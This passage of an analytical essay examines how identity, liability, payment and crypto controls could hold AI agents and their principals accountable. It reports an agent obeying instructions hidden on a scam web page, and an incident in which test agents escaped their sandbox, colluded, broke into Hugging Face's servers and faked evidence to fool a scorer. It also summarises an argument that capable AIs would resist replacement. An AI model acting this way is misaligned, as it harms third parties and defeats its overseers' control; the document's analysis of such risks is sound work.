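Knobel went further in *AI, human accountability and company ownership* (2025), an article in ACAMS Today, a magazine for anti-money-laundering specialists. He imagines somebody asking an agent to design the most appealing shoe. The agent decides to test the design's appeal by selling the shoes, and it needs a company to do so. It registers one online under a false name with a fabricated passport, or buys a ready-made one. The person who asked for the design doesn't know about the company.

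Knobel calls the result a "humanless company" and suspects that some may already exist, though he has no example. Such a company would enjoy limited liability, and the threat of prison wouldn't deter the agent that runs it. He therefore wants every company to have at least one verified human who is liable for what it does. This person should appear before an official or a licensed professional, ideally in the country of registration, when the company is founded and whenever its ownership changes. He would suspend online registration until officials can tell real people from generated video.

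This would make setting up a company much less convenient. EU law requires member states to let people set up at least some private companies online, and in Estonia it takes less than two hours. Knobel replies that a visit to a police station or bank isn't much to ask of somebody who lives nearby. The visit would be a greater burden on the foreign founders Estonia has tried to attract.

### Hiring the one human

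Knobel acknowledges that an agent could hire a nominee over the internet to register a company in person. He doesn't treat this as a failure, since at least one human would then be involved. But in that case his check can establish only that the nominee exists. The official sees a local resident with a genuine passport and cannot tell that the instructions come from an agent, or from Martin.

Nominees are easy to find. Service providers sell them openly, and North Korean IT workers have rented other people's identities to get jobs. The nominee doesn't have to know that the client is software, just as the providers in the e-mail experiment didn't know that their clients were fictitious.

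Liability should at least raise the price. One American provider in the experiment offered to set up an anonymous company for an extra $25. Another, who suspected the client of financing terrorism, wouldn't consider putting a local person's name on a company and its bank accounts for less than $5,000 a month. The $5,000 figure comes from an angry e-mail and isn't a market rate, but it gives some idea of what people might charge when they expect trouble, and it is far more than the $200 price of a server.

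Many people have nothing to lose in a lawsuit. Someone who is broke might sign as a company's nominee for a few hundred dollars, and a court could then hold them liable for millions without collecting any of it. A licensed professional is a better choice of nominee because they could lose their livelihood. They would probably want to know who was really giving the orders, and would charge for finding out.

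In September 2026, after the ruling on shareholders' details, Knobel proposed a more radical way to change the incentives. He thinks ownership registers work badly because a company can ignore them and keep all its rights. Under his proposal, shareholders would be liable for a company's debts in proportion to their shares, and beneficial owners would be liable where the shareholders were insolvent companies. Creditors would then need to know who the shareholders and beneficial owners were. A nominee who held all of B's shares on paper would risk being liable for all of its debts, and so would have a strong reason to keep proof that the shares were really Martin's. But every ordinary investor would lose the protection of limited liability, so governments are unlikely to adopt this just to catch a few agents.

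The AI-run companies that Arbel and colleagues propose must also have human owners, so they would face the same problem with nominees. Even if the owner is honest and solvent, a problem can arise when the owner dies. The shares pass to the heirs, but until somebody tells the registry, a company run by an agent could go on paying its bills under the dead person's name.

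## Why a name on the account is not control of the agent

Suppose all the checks have worked. Martin gave the bank his own passport, the ownership register is correct, and he is alive and answers his phone. If his agent does harm, most people would say that Martin is accountable for it. They could mean any of four things:

- The authorities know that Martin is the agent's principal.
- A court can make Martin pay, because he has money or insurance within its reach.
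- Martin has a reason to supervise the agent before anything goes wrong.
- Martin can notice a problem and stop the agent in time.

Customer checks establish only who the account holder is. A nominee with no money is easy to identify but can't compensate anyone. A rich principal may treat an occasional fine as a business expense. Even a careful principal may be asleep when the agent goes wrong.

### A purchase at one in the morning

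The freelance developer is careful, has some savings and is well known to the bank. One night the developer's agent is looking for a plug-in for the price-comparison website and reads a page where a scammer has hidden instructions. The agent obeys them, renting a second server for $200 and using it to send fake invoices. The times below are invented, but the example doesn't depend on unusual speed.

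| Time | The agent | Everybody else |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, 1:10 a.m. | Orders the server | The bank approves the payment in a second or two |
| 1:20 a.m. | Starts sending invoices | Nobody has noticed |
| 5:00 a.m. | Has sent 100,000 invoices | The first victims pay the scammer |
| 8:30 a.m. | Is still sending | The developer sees the charge and cancels the card |
| 2:00 p.m. | Loses the server | The hosting company reads the complaints and switches it off |
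| The next few weeks | | The developer disputes the charge, and victims go to the police |
| Up to 30 days after a bank suspects something | | A US bank files a report if it has to, which for $200 it probably doesn't |
| The following year | | A victim sues |

The bank knew the developer's name before the agent placed the order, but this didn't change what happened over the next thirteen hours. Cancelling the card didn't switch off the server, and freezing the account wouldn't have either.

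Checks before the payment can prevent the purchase, though each has gaps. A cap limits the agent's spending, which may have little to do with the harm it causes. A cap of $200 a month would have worked here only because the agent had already rented one server. A request for approval would have gone unanswered until morning, which would have been long enough. If the request had come in the afternoon, the developer might well have approved it, since this agent normally pays a hosting company. A twelve-hour delay would have given the developer time to think, but it would be a nuisance when the website needed a server urgently.

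Remedies after the payment impose almost no burden when the agent behaves correctly, whereas caps and delays affect every purchase, including the hundreds that are fine. If the worst outcome is $31 for a dozen eggs, it makes sense to let the payment through and sort out a refund later. A stablecoin transfer deserves a stricter check than a card payment of the same size because it is harder to reverse. Davidovic and Tourpe list tiered human review among the emerging safeguards. Under such a system, a $5 payment might go straight through while a $2,000 one waits for a person.

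### What the name is good for

Traceability can still prevent harm if it changes what principals do beforehand. Suppose a monitoring service costs a developer $1,000 a year. Without it, there is a 1% chance each year that the agent causes $500,000 of damage, and with it there is none. If victims can always find the developer and collect in full, going without monitoring costs the developer an expected $5,000 a year, so the service is worth buying. If they can find the developer only one time in ten, the expected cost drops to $500, and the service is no longer worth buying for the developer.

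This is the best argument for putting a name on every agent's account. It holds even if the authorities are slow, as long as principals expect them to succeed eventually. The principal also gets to choose the precautions, and usually knows more about the agent than a bank does.

Chan and colleagues make a similar argument for identity binding, their term for verifying a legal identity and linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to a licence plate, which lets authorities find a driver without showing the driver's name to everyone on the road. An agent's phone calls, for example, could carry a tag identifying the person who controls it, which would help against scams. They expect honest users to benefit too, because people are more willing to deal with an agent if they know they can get redress.

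### When being liable isn't enough

If the developer owns only $20,000, a court can't collect more than that, so the expected cost of going without monitoring is $200 a year, even if victims can always trace the developer. Lawyers call such a defendant judgment-proof. The usual remedy is compulsory insurance, as with cars. The insurer would then have a reason to ask how the developer supervises the agent, and could refuse cover or charge more. Chan and colleagues mention insurers among the parties that might take responsibility for some of an agent's actions, and an ID could name the insurer as well as the user.

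Some harms are too large for anyone to pay for. A company worth $1 billion can lose at most $1 billion, whether its agent causes $1 billion of damage or $50 billion, so liability gives it no extra reason to prevent the larger loss. Money also can't compensate people who have died. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, has proposed punitive damages for smaller accidents that could easily have been catastrophes, so that companies pay for the risk while they still can. This would help only if a smaller accident happened first, and courts would have to guess how close it came to something worse.

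Liability also works badly when an agent is hijacked, because the person named in its records is a victim. Users have persuaded some agents that hold cryptocurrency to send money to strangers. Holding the developer liable for the fake invoices may encourage better security, but it does little to deter the scammer. It may also be unfair, since even specialists can't yet make language models reliably ignore planted instructions.

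Some people are named as responsible for a system but have no real say in what it does. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls their position a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact to protect the passengers. Elish argues that the human nearest to an automated system can similarly absorb the blame, protecting the system's reputation. One of her cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off without warning when ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots had about four minutes to understand the situation.

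An employee who has to approve 400 agent payments a day is in a similar position. The employee's name is on every payment, but reading them properly would take longer than the working day. A rule that demands one accountable human for every agent could create many such jobs, especially if companies can choose a junior person. Recording more than one name would help. Chan and colleagues point out that responsibility might be shared by the employee who uses an agent, the managers who review its actions and the company.

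### OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face

The July 2026 incident is a useful test because nearly everything that makes a principal accountable was in place. OpenAI, a wealthy and well-known company, was both principal and operator. It had strong reasons to avoid a scandal and could switch off the systems the agents were running on.

OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. Most of the agents used an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and a few used GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model, with some of its safeguards off. In the test, called ExploitGym, an agent gets a known flaw in a program and has to use it to break in. According to OpenAI's technical report, 198 of the 898 tasks have never been solved by any model, and some of those are probably impossible. The agents weren't supposed to have internet access or contact with one another, but they got both through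 a shared service they could use to get software packages.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through the package service. About 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were mainly trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Their recorded reasoning shows that they recognised the attack was outside their task.

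METR is an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Its account rests on six days at OpenAI by a team of three, who had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that sometimes made mistakes. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR didn't check OpenAI's own report, so the dates below, apart from Hugging Face's cut-off, are largely OpenAI's:

- **26 May:** During earlier training, agents reach the internet through a flaw in the package service. Around this time an internal team sees some of the unauthorised access.
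- **27 June:** A monitoring tool raises an alert. Staff trace the activity to ExploitGym but advise that the run needn't stop.
- **5 July:** After the package service crashes, staff discover that agents had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI rebuilds it, and the tests resume on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents get back onto the internet.
- **10 July:** An agent finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them.
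- **11 July:** An agent runs its first command on a Hugging Face server. In under 13 hours, agents have administrator-level access to several groups of servers.
- **13 July:** Hugging Face cuts the agents off.
- **16 July:** Hugging Face discloses the break-in. The next day OpenAI, which is a customer, gets in touch to ask whether its own data was affected.
- **20 July:** After a new alert the day before, OpenAI finds evidence that the attacker was probably its own agents.

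The victim stopped the attack a week before the operator knew that it was running the agents responsible. Even the wave of agents that stopped early on 12 July may have had nothing to do with the attack. METR thinks some outside process probably ended their runs but couldn't identify it.

OpenAI could have stopped the agents at any time if it had understood what they were doing. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signals that the company missed or failed to act on. Blaming the on-call staff who let the run continue on 27 June could put them in Elish's crumple zone. OpenAI's report describes gaps in the wider organisation, such as leaders who didn't understand what the messages between agents meant. The company now plans to decide who may pause an experiment and which warnings staff must pass on.

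### Could a payment control have mattered?

It probably wouldn't have stopped this attack. The agents got in by using credentials that people had accidentally published and by exploiting flaws in Hugging Face's software. They relayed commands through a container, a kind of rented virtual computer, which another company's customer was already paying for. None of these steps needed a purchase. OpenAI supplied the computing power for the agents themselves, and its bank would have seen a large AI company paying its usual bills.

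Identity checks didn't help much either. Some agents tried to open Hugging Face accounts, but OpenAI has found no case where they succeeded. Hugging Face rejected some requests as automated because they came from an OpenAI server. But with the leaked credentials, agents could act as existing users, so an investigator who looked up the account holders would have found people uninvolved in the attack. Tracing the container would likewise have led to the customer who had rented it. Investigators found a trail to OpenAI through technical traces, including the address of OpenAI's package service and another company's customer account that the agents had used to store files.

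Limiting the agents' computing power, rather than their spending, might have made some difference. OpenAI found that agents allowed to reason more were more likely to join the message board. A tighter limit would probably have meant fewer agents in the attack, but it would also have defeated part of the test's purpose, which was to show what the models could do at their best.

Payment controls would be more likely to work against someone who tried the same thing without owning a data centre. METR used roughly $400,000 worth of computing, provided free by OpenAI, just to analyse what the agents had done. Running tens of thousands of agents for days must also be expensive. An outsider would have to buy or steal that computing. A purchase that large is much easier to notice than a $200 server, but the seller would still have to ask what the customer was using it for.

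Like payment approvals, the measures OpenAI has announced since then mostly take effect before harm is done. In one of its coding products, a second model can review risky actions before the first carries them out. OpenAI says this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in the runs it tested. OpenAI is also expanding software that checks its models' reasoning for signs of trouble. If the software raises a severe alarm and staff can't rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes, they are expected to pause the work. OpenAI claims that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been early enough, but the alert on 27 June came even earlier.

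### Agent IDs and the systems around them

Chan and colleagues propose building some of this protection outside the AI company, in shared systems they call "agent infrastructure." These systems would surround agents much as traffic lights and speed cameras supplement driving lessons. One part, an agent ID, would identify a particular running copy of an agent (an "instance"), because two copies of one model can have different users and tools. The ID could link to the user's legal identity and hold certificates about the agent, such as which tools it may use or how much autonomy it has.

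Proponents of agent IDs say they would let other people and agents refuse to deal with an agent that lacks certain safeguards, much as a web browser warns about an insecure site. They also say IDs would make it harder for one person to pose as a thousand independent users, and could provide evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal.

An ID is only useful if others recognise it and insist on it. Chan and colleagues acknowledge this, and they also warn that someone could strip identity data from an agent's output. The Hugging Face agents used stolen credentials, which identified the credentials' owners rather than the agents. Even if OpenAI had given each agent an ID, the agents could have left it out and presented a user's leaked credential instead, unless Hugging Face had refused all software without an ID. That would have turned away many legitimate users, because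 Hugging Face exists largely to serve software.

Other parts of their proposal come closer to controlling the agent. "Oversight layers" let a user or manager intervene in an agent's actions, and "rollbacks" undo them. Both are useful even to a single company, because they don't depend on other parties recognising an agent's ID. For example, a company could reverse an agent's mistaken change to its payroll. It couldn't retrieve private data that an agent had already copied to a public website, as happened in July. Chan and colleagues decline to rank their proposals, but if the aim is to stop an agent in time, oversight layers seem more urgent than IDs.

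### Giving an AI something to lose

Liability works through a human who has something to lose. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026) that the law should deal with AI systems directly, as they also do in their paper with Arbel. They are writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning future systems at least as capable as people, with long-term goals that may differ from ours. They propose letting such systems own property, make contracts and sue for damages.

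The argument is that an AI today belongs to a company, which will want to replace it if their goals don't match well enough. An AI whose goals overlap with its owner's by 40% is worth much less to the owner than one whose goals overlap by 80%. A capable AI would foresee being replaced and have a reason to resist, which would give people a stronger reason to shut it down. Threatening it with legal penalties adds little, because it already expects to be switched off.

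In their view, a right not to be switched off doesn't solve the problem either. People couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AI became more powerful, and the right would benefit the AI only at people's expense. The two sides also couldn't sign a peace treaty, because after a serious breach there might be nobody left to sue. Ordinary trade is different because both sides gain from each deal and can look forward to the next. For example, people might offer computing power in return for a cure for a disease.

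Some invented numbers show how this is supposed to work. Each side can leave the other alone or attack, and higher numbers are better for the side that is choosing:

| If the other side | Peace without trade | Attack without trade | Peace with trade | Attack with trade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps the peace | 3 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Attacks | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Without trade, each side does better by attacking whatever the other does, so both attack and get 1, although both could have had 3. This is the prisoner's dilemma. With trade, a side that expects peace does better by keeping it, but a side that expects an attack should still attack first. In this example, trade therefore makes peace possible but doesn't guarantee it. Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that these rights are not a panacea and that catastrophic conflict could still arise in many ways.

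They note that companies already have such rights without being human, and in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, they extend the comparison to nation-states. Windfall Trust's *AI Rights for Human Flourishing* also argues that giving AGI property and contract rights would benefit the economy as a whole.

Salib and Goldstein use comparative advantage to answer the objection that people may soon have nothing to sell. Suppose an AI can earn $10,000 an hour designing drugs and is also better than any human at inspecting laboratories. It still does better by paying a person $50 an hour for the inspections and spending its own time on drugs. Trade can therefore remain worthwhile, but the AI might still gain more by taking people's land and electricity than by trading with them.

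Denton would have a different objection, since his proposal rests on the idea that money makes an agent more capable. An AI that owned property could use it to buy what it needed to do without people. Property rights might keep an AI peaceful while it is weak but also help it become strong. Much would then depend on when governments granted these rights and whether they could withdraw them from an AI that already owned a great deal.

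The behavior of the agents in the Hugging Face case also did not fit the theory well. Many existed for only a few days, so they had little future trade to protect. Some volunteered for experiments likely to ruin their own task because the results might help the others. Taking one such agent's savings might not deter the rest. The agents also wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had found their answers and fail them for cheating, but instead of giving up, they worked hard to fake the evidence. Salib and Goldstein could take this as support for their doubts about penalties, but it also weakens the case that the risk of losing property would make such agents careful.

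If an AI owned an account, the bank could put the AI's own name on it, and there might be no human principal to trace. A victim could claim against the balance, which is better than a claim against a nominee with no money. But the victim could claim only after the harm, and an agent that expected to lose the case could spend the money first.

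## Crypto: where the link to a person breaks and where it can be restored

An AI agent that holds the key to an unhosted crypto wallet can spend the money in it, even if the agent has no property rights. No bank has a record linking the wallet's balance to a name.

### Why a wallet needs no name

A bank account is a debt that the bank owes its customer, so the bank would want to know who the customer was even if no law required it. A bitcoin balance isn't a debt. It is an entry in a shared ledger, and anyone who has the right key can move it. (A stablecoin issuer does owe somebody dollars, but usually only the direct customers who can redeem tokens with it.)

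To create a wallet, a program picks a random number of up to 78 digits as the private key and calculates an address from it. The calculation is practically impossible to reverse, so the owner can publish the address without revealing the key. Nobody hands out keys or keeps a list of them, and there are so many possible keys that two people will practically never pick the same one by accident. An agent could create a thousand wallets in about a second without going online.

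A valid signature on a payment proves only that the payer has the key. The payer could be the developer, the developer's agent or someone who copied the key from the developer's laptop.

A new wallet is empty, though, until someone sends it money. Many blockchains also charge a small fee in their own coin, so a wallet with $200 of stablecoin may be unable to make a payment until someone sends it a few cents of that coin. Investigators can try to find out who sent it. In its seventh update on crypto rules, FATF (2026) mentions new services that make these fee payments harder to trace.

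Of the 66 jurisdictions that rated the risk of payments between unhosted wallets for FATF, 58 called it high, but only 31 of 133 jurisdictions collect and assess data on them. FATF tried to estimate their volume, but the figures from different companies differed too much.

### Exchanges and custodial wallets

There are four main points where somebody can regain some control over the money or find out whose it is:

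| Where | Who can act | How fast | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Custodial wallet | The firm that holds the key | Before each payment | Money that has already moved to an unhosted wallet |
| Exchange or other off-ramp | The exchange, by refusing to convert or pay out | Before the payout, if it notices a problem | Money spent as crypto or sold to an unlicensed broker |
| Stablecoin with a freeze function | The issuer | Often within hours of deciding, but much later if it waits for a court order | Tokens that move first, and coins nobody can freeze |
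| Public ledger | Investigators and the firms that sell tracing software | Minutes for a simple trail, months for a complicated one | The payment itself, which tracing doesn't stop |

A custodial wallet gives the most control. An exchange sees only what enters and leaves its own accounts, but that can still reveal a lot. FATF describes a group of customers at an Indian exchange who repeatedly deposited the stablecoin USDT, sold it immediately and withdrew rupees. Their IP addresses were in Southeast Asia, and several had used the same device. Staff eventually reached 21 of them through a messaging app. India's financial intelligence unit concluded that Indians working in scam centres, mainly in Cambodia and Myanmar, were sending their wages home. The exchange had identified workers, some apparently trafficked, rather than the people who ran the centres.

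Customers can also avoid careful exchanges by swapping stablecoins for cash through unlicensed brokers and peer-to-peer platforms, or by using some offshore exchanges that ask few questions. FATF has seen offshore exchanges pose as ordinary retail customers to open accounts at licensed exchanges, which then don't know whose trades they are handling.

The Travel Rule is meant to make exchanges pass a customer's name to the next exchange. Adoption rose from 73% to 83% of the jurisdictions that answered this part of FATF's survey, but partly because the number answering fell from 117 to 109. The number with a law rose only from 85 to 91. The answers are self-reported, and 58 of the 205 jurisdictions in FATF's network didn't respond to the survey at all. Enforcement also looks weaker in the detailed figures, which show that 55 of the 91 jurisdictions with a law (60%, not "almost half") had taken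 no action.

When a customer withdraws crypto to an unhosted wallet, there is no second exchange to receive the customer's name. Under FATF's guidance, the exchange should ask its own customer who the recipient is. Since the end of 2024, EU rules have also required the exchange to check that the customer controls the wallet when they transfer more than €1,000 to a wallet of their own. A developer could pass this check honestly and then give an AI agent the key.

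From July 2027 the EU will also ban anonymous crypto accounts, under the same regulation that tightens its beneficial ownership rules. Exchanges and custodians will not be allowed to keep accounts for customers they haven't identified, or accounts that help to hide transactions, for instance through privacy coins, whose ledgers conceal who paid whom. The ban doesn't make unhosted wallets illegal, and it exempts wallet software companies that have no access to the keys. Since EU exchanges already have to identify their customers, the ban will probably affect privacy coins most.

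### Freezing a stablecoin

A stablecoin is a program on a blockchain that records how many tokens each address holds. In the big dollar stablecoins, the program also contains a list of blocked addresses that only the issuer can edit. The program rejects every transfer from an address on the list, so the issuer doesn't need help from the company that made the wallet. This is probably the most powerful control in crypto for stopping an agent.

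Stablecoin issuers often freeze funds. Tether, which issues USDT, claims to have helped freeze over $4.4 billion and to work with 340 law enforcement agencies in 65 countries, according to DL News' *Tether helps US feds by freezing $344m in USDT tied to crime*. Batycka's *Tether freezes 30x more value than Circle as stablecoin blacklists surge* cites a count by the compliance firm AMLBot, which found that between 2023 and 2025 Tether froze about $3.3 billion at 7,268 addresses, while its main competitor, Circle, froze $109 million at 372. These counts depend on the method. ForkLog cites the analytics firm Elliptic, which put the total for all issuers at the end of 2025 at only about 5,700 wallets.

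Part of the difference between the two companies is policy. Circle acts mainly on orders from courts and regulators. EMM Legal's *Can Frozen USDT Be Challenged?* explains that Tether often acts on a police request before formal legal proceedings begin, and sometimes on its own analysis of the ledger. Circle's approach protects the owner more but takes longer, and critics called it too slow after hackers stole nearly $300 million this spring. Tether can also destroy frozen tokens and issue replacements to compensate a victim.

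Even Tether sometimes freezes wallets too late. AMLBot reported in 2025 that about $78 million had left targeted wallets after Tether began the freezing process but before the freezes took effect. An agent that monitors its own wallet could move its funds in that gap faster than most people could.

The average address that Tether froze held about $450,000, according to AMLBot. An agent's wallet might never hold more than the $200 it needs for its next server, and police are unlikely to request a freeze over that sum. Issuers would have to start freezing wallets because of what the agent was doing, and someone would have to report that activity to them.

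FATF cites an estimate by the analytics firm Chainalysis that stablecoins made up 84% of the $154 billion in illicit crypto transactions in 2025, or roughly $129 billion. Issuers have frozen far less than this, but the two figures don't show what share they catch, because the transaction total can count the same tokens several times as they pass between wallets. The figures suggest that criminals are willing to risk a freeze in return for a stable price and plenty of buyers.

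DAI, a stablecoin backed largely by other crypto assets, has no freeze function. FATF expects that freezes of USDT in mid-2025 may push sanctioned Iranian organisations towards coins like DAI. Freezing also works less well on "wrapped" tokens, which are copies that circulate on another blockchain, because the issuer of the original doesn't control the program that runs the copies. The issuer could freeze the originals held in reserve, but that would hurt everyone who owned a copy.

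A Cambodian financial conglomerate launched its own dollar stablecoin, which it marketed as immune to freezing. FATF links the launch to an earlier incident in which another issuer froze more than $29 million in a wallet connected to the group. US and British authorities found that the group laundered at least $4 billion between 2021 and 2025. A coin like this is useful among people who already deal with its issuer. An agent trying to rent a server would still have to find a hosting company that accepts the coin, or swap it for a better-known one.

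The United States is making the freeze function compulsory. The GENIUS Act, which became law in July 2025, treats issuers of dollar stablecoins as financial institutions under US anti-money-laundering law. They must identify their customers, report suspicious transactions, comply with sanctions and have the technical ability to block or freeze tokens when the law requires it. Foreign issuers must also be able to obey orders to block or freeze tokens if they want trading platforms to offer their coins to Americans. The act takes effect no later than 18 January 2027.

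In April 2026, the Treasury proposed detailed rules that would require issuers to be able to freeze tokens even on the secondary market, where most holders have never dealt with the issuer. But issuers would generally not have to search that market for suspicious transfers to report. An agent could therefore make suspicious transfers from a wallet that the issuer is able to freeze, without the issuer being required to look for them.

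FATF also suggests a much stricter option for some cases, called allow-listing, in which the program rejects every transfer unless the issuer has already approved the addresses. If the issuer approved only people it had identified, nobody could use the coin from an anonymous wallet. The coin would also lose much of its appeal, because people like stablecoins partly for the ability to send them to anyone.

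### Following the money, and scoring it

Every transfer on an ordinary public blockchain stays visible, so anyone can follow tokens from one address to the next. Tracing firms sell software that groups addresses with the same apparent owner and labels the known ones, such as those of exchanges. In a French case that FATF describes, an exchange noticed a customer sending small, regular amounts of stablecoin to an outside wallet. Tracing software showed that the wallet was directly linked to addresses sanctioned for terrorist financing. The exchange had the customer's name and reported it.

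Without a firm like this somewhere along the trail, investigators have only an accurate record of payments between unknown people. The trail may also be less clear than it looks, because tracing firms classify addresses differently, which makes their results hard to compare. FATF's *Targeted Report on Regulatory Challenges from Decentralised Finance (DeFi)* (2026) adds that the main tools don't yet cover many of the newer, specialised blockchains. Tracing also can't stop anything, as the theft from the exchange Bybit in February 2025 showed.

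In August 2025, economists at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, proposed using the ledger to score coins. Crypto that came only from wallets on an approved list would score 100, and crypto from known criminal wallets would score 0. Exchanges would check the score before converting crypto into ordinary money and could refuse anything below a minimum. The system could follow particular bitcoins, but for stablecoins it would have to score the wallet, because tokens at one address are interchangeable.

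Suppose a wallet holds 150 tokens from an identified exchange customer and 50 from a scam. A simple average would give it a score of 75 out of 100. A lenient country might accept that and refuse only wallets with very low scores. A strict one might require 100, so everyone who had held the money would need to be on the approved list.

The scheme is attractive because a check at the off-ramp could affect much earlier payments. A hosting company that feared being left with tokens it couldn't sell would look up the agent's wallet before accepting them. But the score depends on where the money came from, not on what it is paying for. An agent that earned its tokens by writing code for honest clients would have a good score, even if it used them to rent servers for sending fake invoices. The lenient version also wouldn't reveal who the agent's principal was. The strict version might, although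 the person on the approved list could be a nominee.

### Software with nobody in charge

An agent can swap one coin for another without opening an account at an exchange by using a smart contract, a program on a blockchain that holds crypto and pays it out according to its code. Trading and lending through such programs is called decentralised finance (DeFi).

FATF doesn't regulate software, so its standards depend on finding a person behind the software. If somebody controls a DeFi service or has enough influence over it, for example by being able to change its code, that person counts as a virtual asset service provider and must check customers. In theory, this applies even if nobody can identify the person in control. If no one has control, the service falls outside the standards, though FATF believes many services are decentralised in name only.

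Few governments have acted on this. In the 2026 survey, 132 of 142 jurisdictions hadn't identified any DeFi service in their territory that they ought to regulate. Four required licences or registration, and two had licensed or registered a service. One of the few examples in FATF's DeFi report is a trading service in Bermuda that volunteered for regulation. It checks identity documents and is allowed to serve up to 1,000 active users.

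A US court has considered what the authorities can do when nobody is in charge. Tornado Cash is a mixer, a set of smart contracts that pools people's crypto so that outsiders can't easily match withdrawals to deposits. Its developers gave up the power to change the main contracts in 2020. In August 2022 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on it, claiming that criminals and others had passed more than $7 billion through it since 2019. This made it illegal for Americans to use the contracts, even for something harmless like a private donation.

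Six Tornado Cash users sued, and in November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled for them in *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury*. The sanctions law lets the government block property in which a foreign person has an interest. The court held that the unchangeable contracts weren't property, because nobody could own them or keep anyone else from using them. The court left any gap in the law for Congress to fill. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from the sanctions list in March 2025.

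The ruling covers only one sanctions law and contracts that nobody can alter, which is narrower than some crypto supporters suggest. It doesn't protect people involved with those contracts. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, one of the developers, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, though it couldn't agree on the more serious charges. The sanctions had some effect while they lasted. The project's website went offline, Circle froze the USDC in the contracts, and use of the mixer fell sharply. But the contracts kept running, so anyone with the technical skill to use them without the website could still do so, and an agent would probably have that skill.

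### Marino and Juels's three harms

Bill Marino and Ari Juels, in *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts*, ask what happens when such programs and AI agents come together. Their example is an agent whose operator tells it to increase its crypto holdings however it likes. It sets up a smart contract that runs a pyramid scheme. They argue that crypto adds three kinds of harm that wouldn't arise if the agent had only ordinary money:

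- **Autonomy:** nobody can easily stop the agent or undo what it did. The pyramid scheme may go on taking people's money after its creator has been switched off.
- **Anonymity:** the victims can't tell which agent wrote the contract. They may not even know that it was an agent, which also makes it hard to judge how common the problem is.
- **Automaticity:** a smart contract can pay out automatically when somebody has done a job. Strangers might therefore work for an agent they had no reason to trust, including on a crime.

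Marino and Juels concede to their critics that exchanges can identify users, issuers can freeze stablecoins and the ledger is public. They also acknowledge that Ethereum's users once rolled back the effects of a theft, and that some contracts have a built-in way to shut them down. They accept that fears about misbehaving AI may be exaggerated, or that researchers may find ways to make agents safe.

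The critics can also say that these are old crypto harms, now caused by agents. Marino and Juels reply that agents operate on a larger scale, make mistakes and may acquire goals that nobody gave them. This reply is strongest for autonomy, because a human fraudster knows about the fraud, whereas the operator in the example may not know the pyramid scheme exists. It is weaker for anonymity, which is much the same problem whether a person or an agent holds the key.

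Automaticity seems the weakest of the three, at least for now. The contract needs confirmation that the job was done, which is easy to get for a delivery of data but hard for most physical work. The agent also doesn't need automaticity for ordinary purchases. A hosting company that gets its $200 in advance, for example, doesn't need to trust the customer.

Their description of crypto as nearly impossible to control fits bitcoin better than the stablecoins an agent would probably use to pay for things. This matters for the guardrails they propose. Some would limit an agent's use of its wallet, for example by capping spending or requiring a human to also sign each payment. Others would change the crypto itself by making transactions reversible and adding kill switches to smart contracts. They also suggest that stablecoin issuers could require evidence of human approval, such as a fingerprint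 check on a phone, before an unusual transaction.

Marino and Juels want to apply these limits only to agents, because crypto users would resist them otherwise. But a wallet address looks the same whether a person or an agent uses it, which is also the problem with Denton's separate tier for agents. Requiring a human signature works if the principal sets up the wallet that way, but it doesn't cover a second wallet that the agent creates for itself.

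Testing agents before release avoids this difficulty, because the developer doesn't need to recognise anybody's wallet. Marino and Juels would test whether an agent creates scams or hides its transactions when it has crypto. They would also test agents without crypto, since an agent may learn to use a blockchain without being given the tools. The tests only help if the developer acts on the results.

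### If the hosting company accepts stablecoins

Denton has two answers to the worry about crypto. First, most of what an agent would want to buy, including labour, is still in the regulated economy, so the crypto has to pass through an off-ramp. Second, even decentralised networks tend to develop large hubs over time, such as exchanges and stablecoin issuers, which can also become chokepoints. He accepts that crypto's capacity for decentralisation is real and may require new solutions.

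The first answer becomes weaker if suppliers take stablecoins. Suppose an agent rents a server with 200 tokens that a client paid into its unhosted wallet. The chance of anyone stopping the payment depends on how the hosting company handles its money:

- The company may use a payment processor that turns the tokens into dollars immediately. The processor can check the agent's address against blacklists and refuse the payment.
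- It may collect tokens in its own wallet and sell them at an exchange once a month. The exchange knows the company and sees one large deposit. By then the agent has had its server for weeks.
- It may pay its own bills in stablecoin. If its suppliers do the same, the tokens may not reach an off-ramp for a long time.

In the second case the off-ramp still exists, but its customer is the hosting company. A regulator could use the off-ramp to press the company to identify its users, but not to block this particular agent. A card network could apply similar pressure by threatening the company's merchant account. In the third case even the pressure on the company is weak.

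FATF raises the same concern in its DeFi report, warning that regulated on-ramps and off-ramps may offer less protection as people stop needing to convert their crypto. FATF already reports purchases made without conversion by North Korean organisations, which have used USDT in deals for military equipment and copper, and by Iranian ones, which have bought drone parts with crypto. These buyers had few alternatives, and their sellers were prepared to break sanctions. FATF says there is still little data on stablecoin payments for goods and services in general, so it is hard to tell how many ordinary hosting companies an agent could pay this way.

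Denton's second answer is more convincing. By mid-2025, 90% of stablecoins were centralised, and the issuer of a centralised stablecoin usually keeps some control over it wherever it circulates. As more suppliers accept tokens directly, more payments depend on a few issuers instead of thousands of banks. An issuer may choose a country with weak rules, but it probably also wants access to American customers, and the GENIUS Act allows that only if the issuer can freeze tokens.

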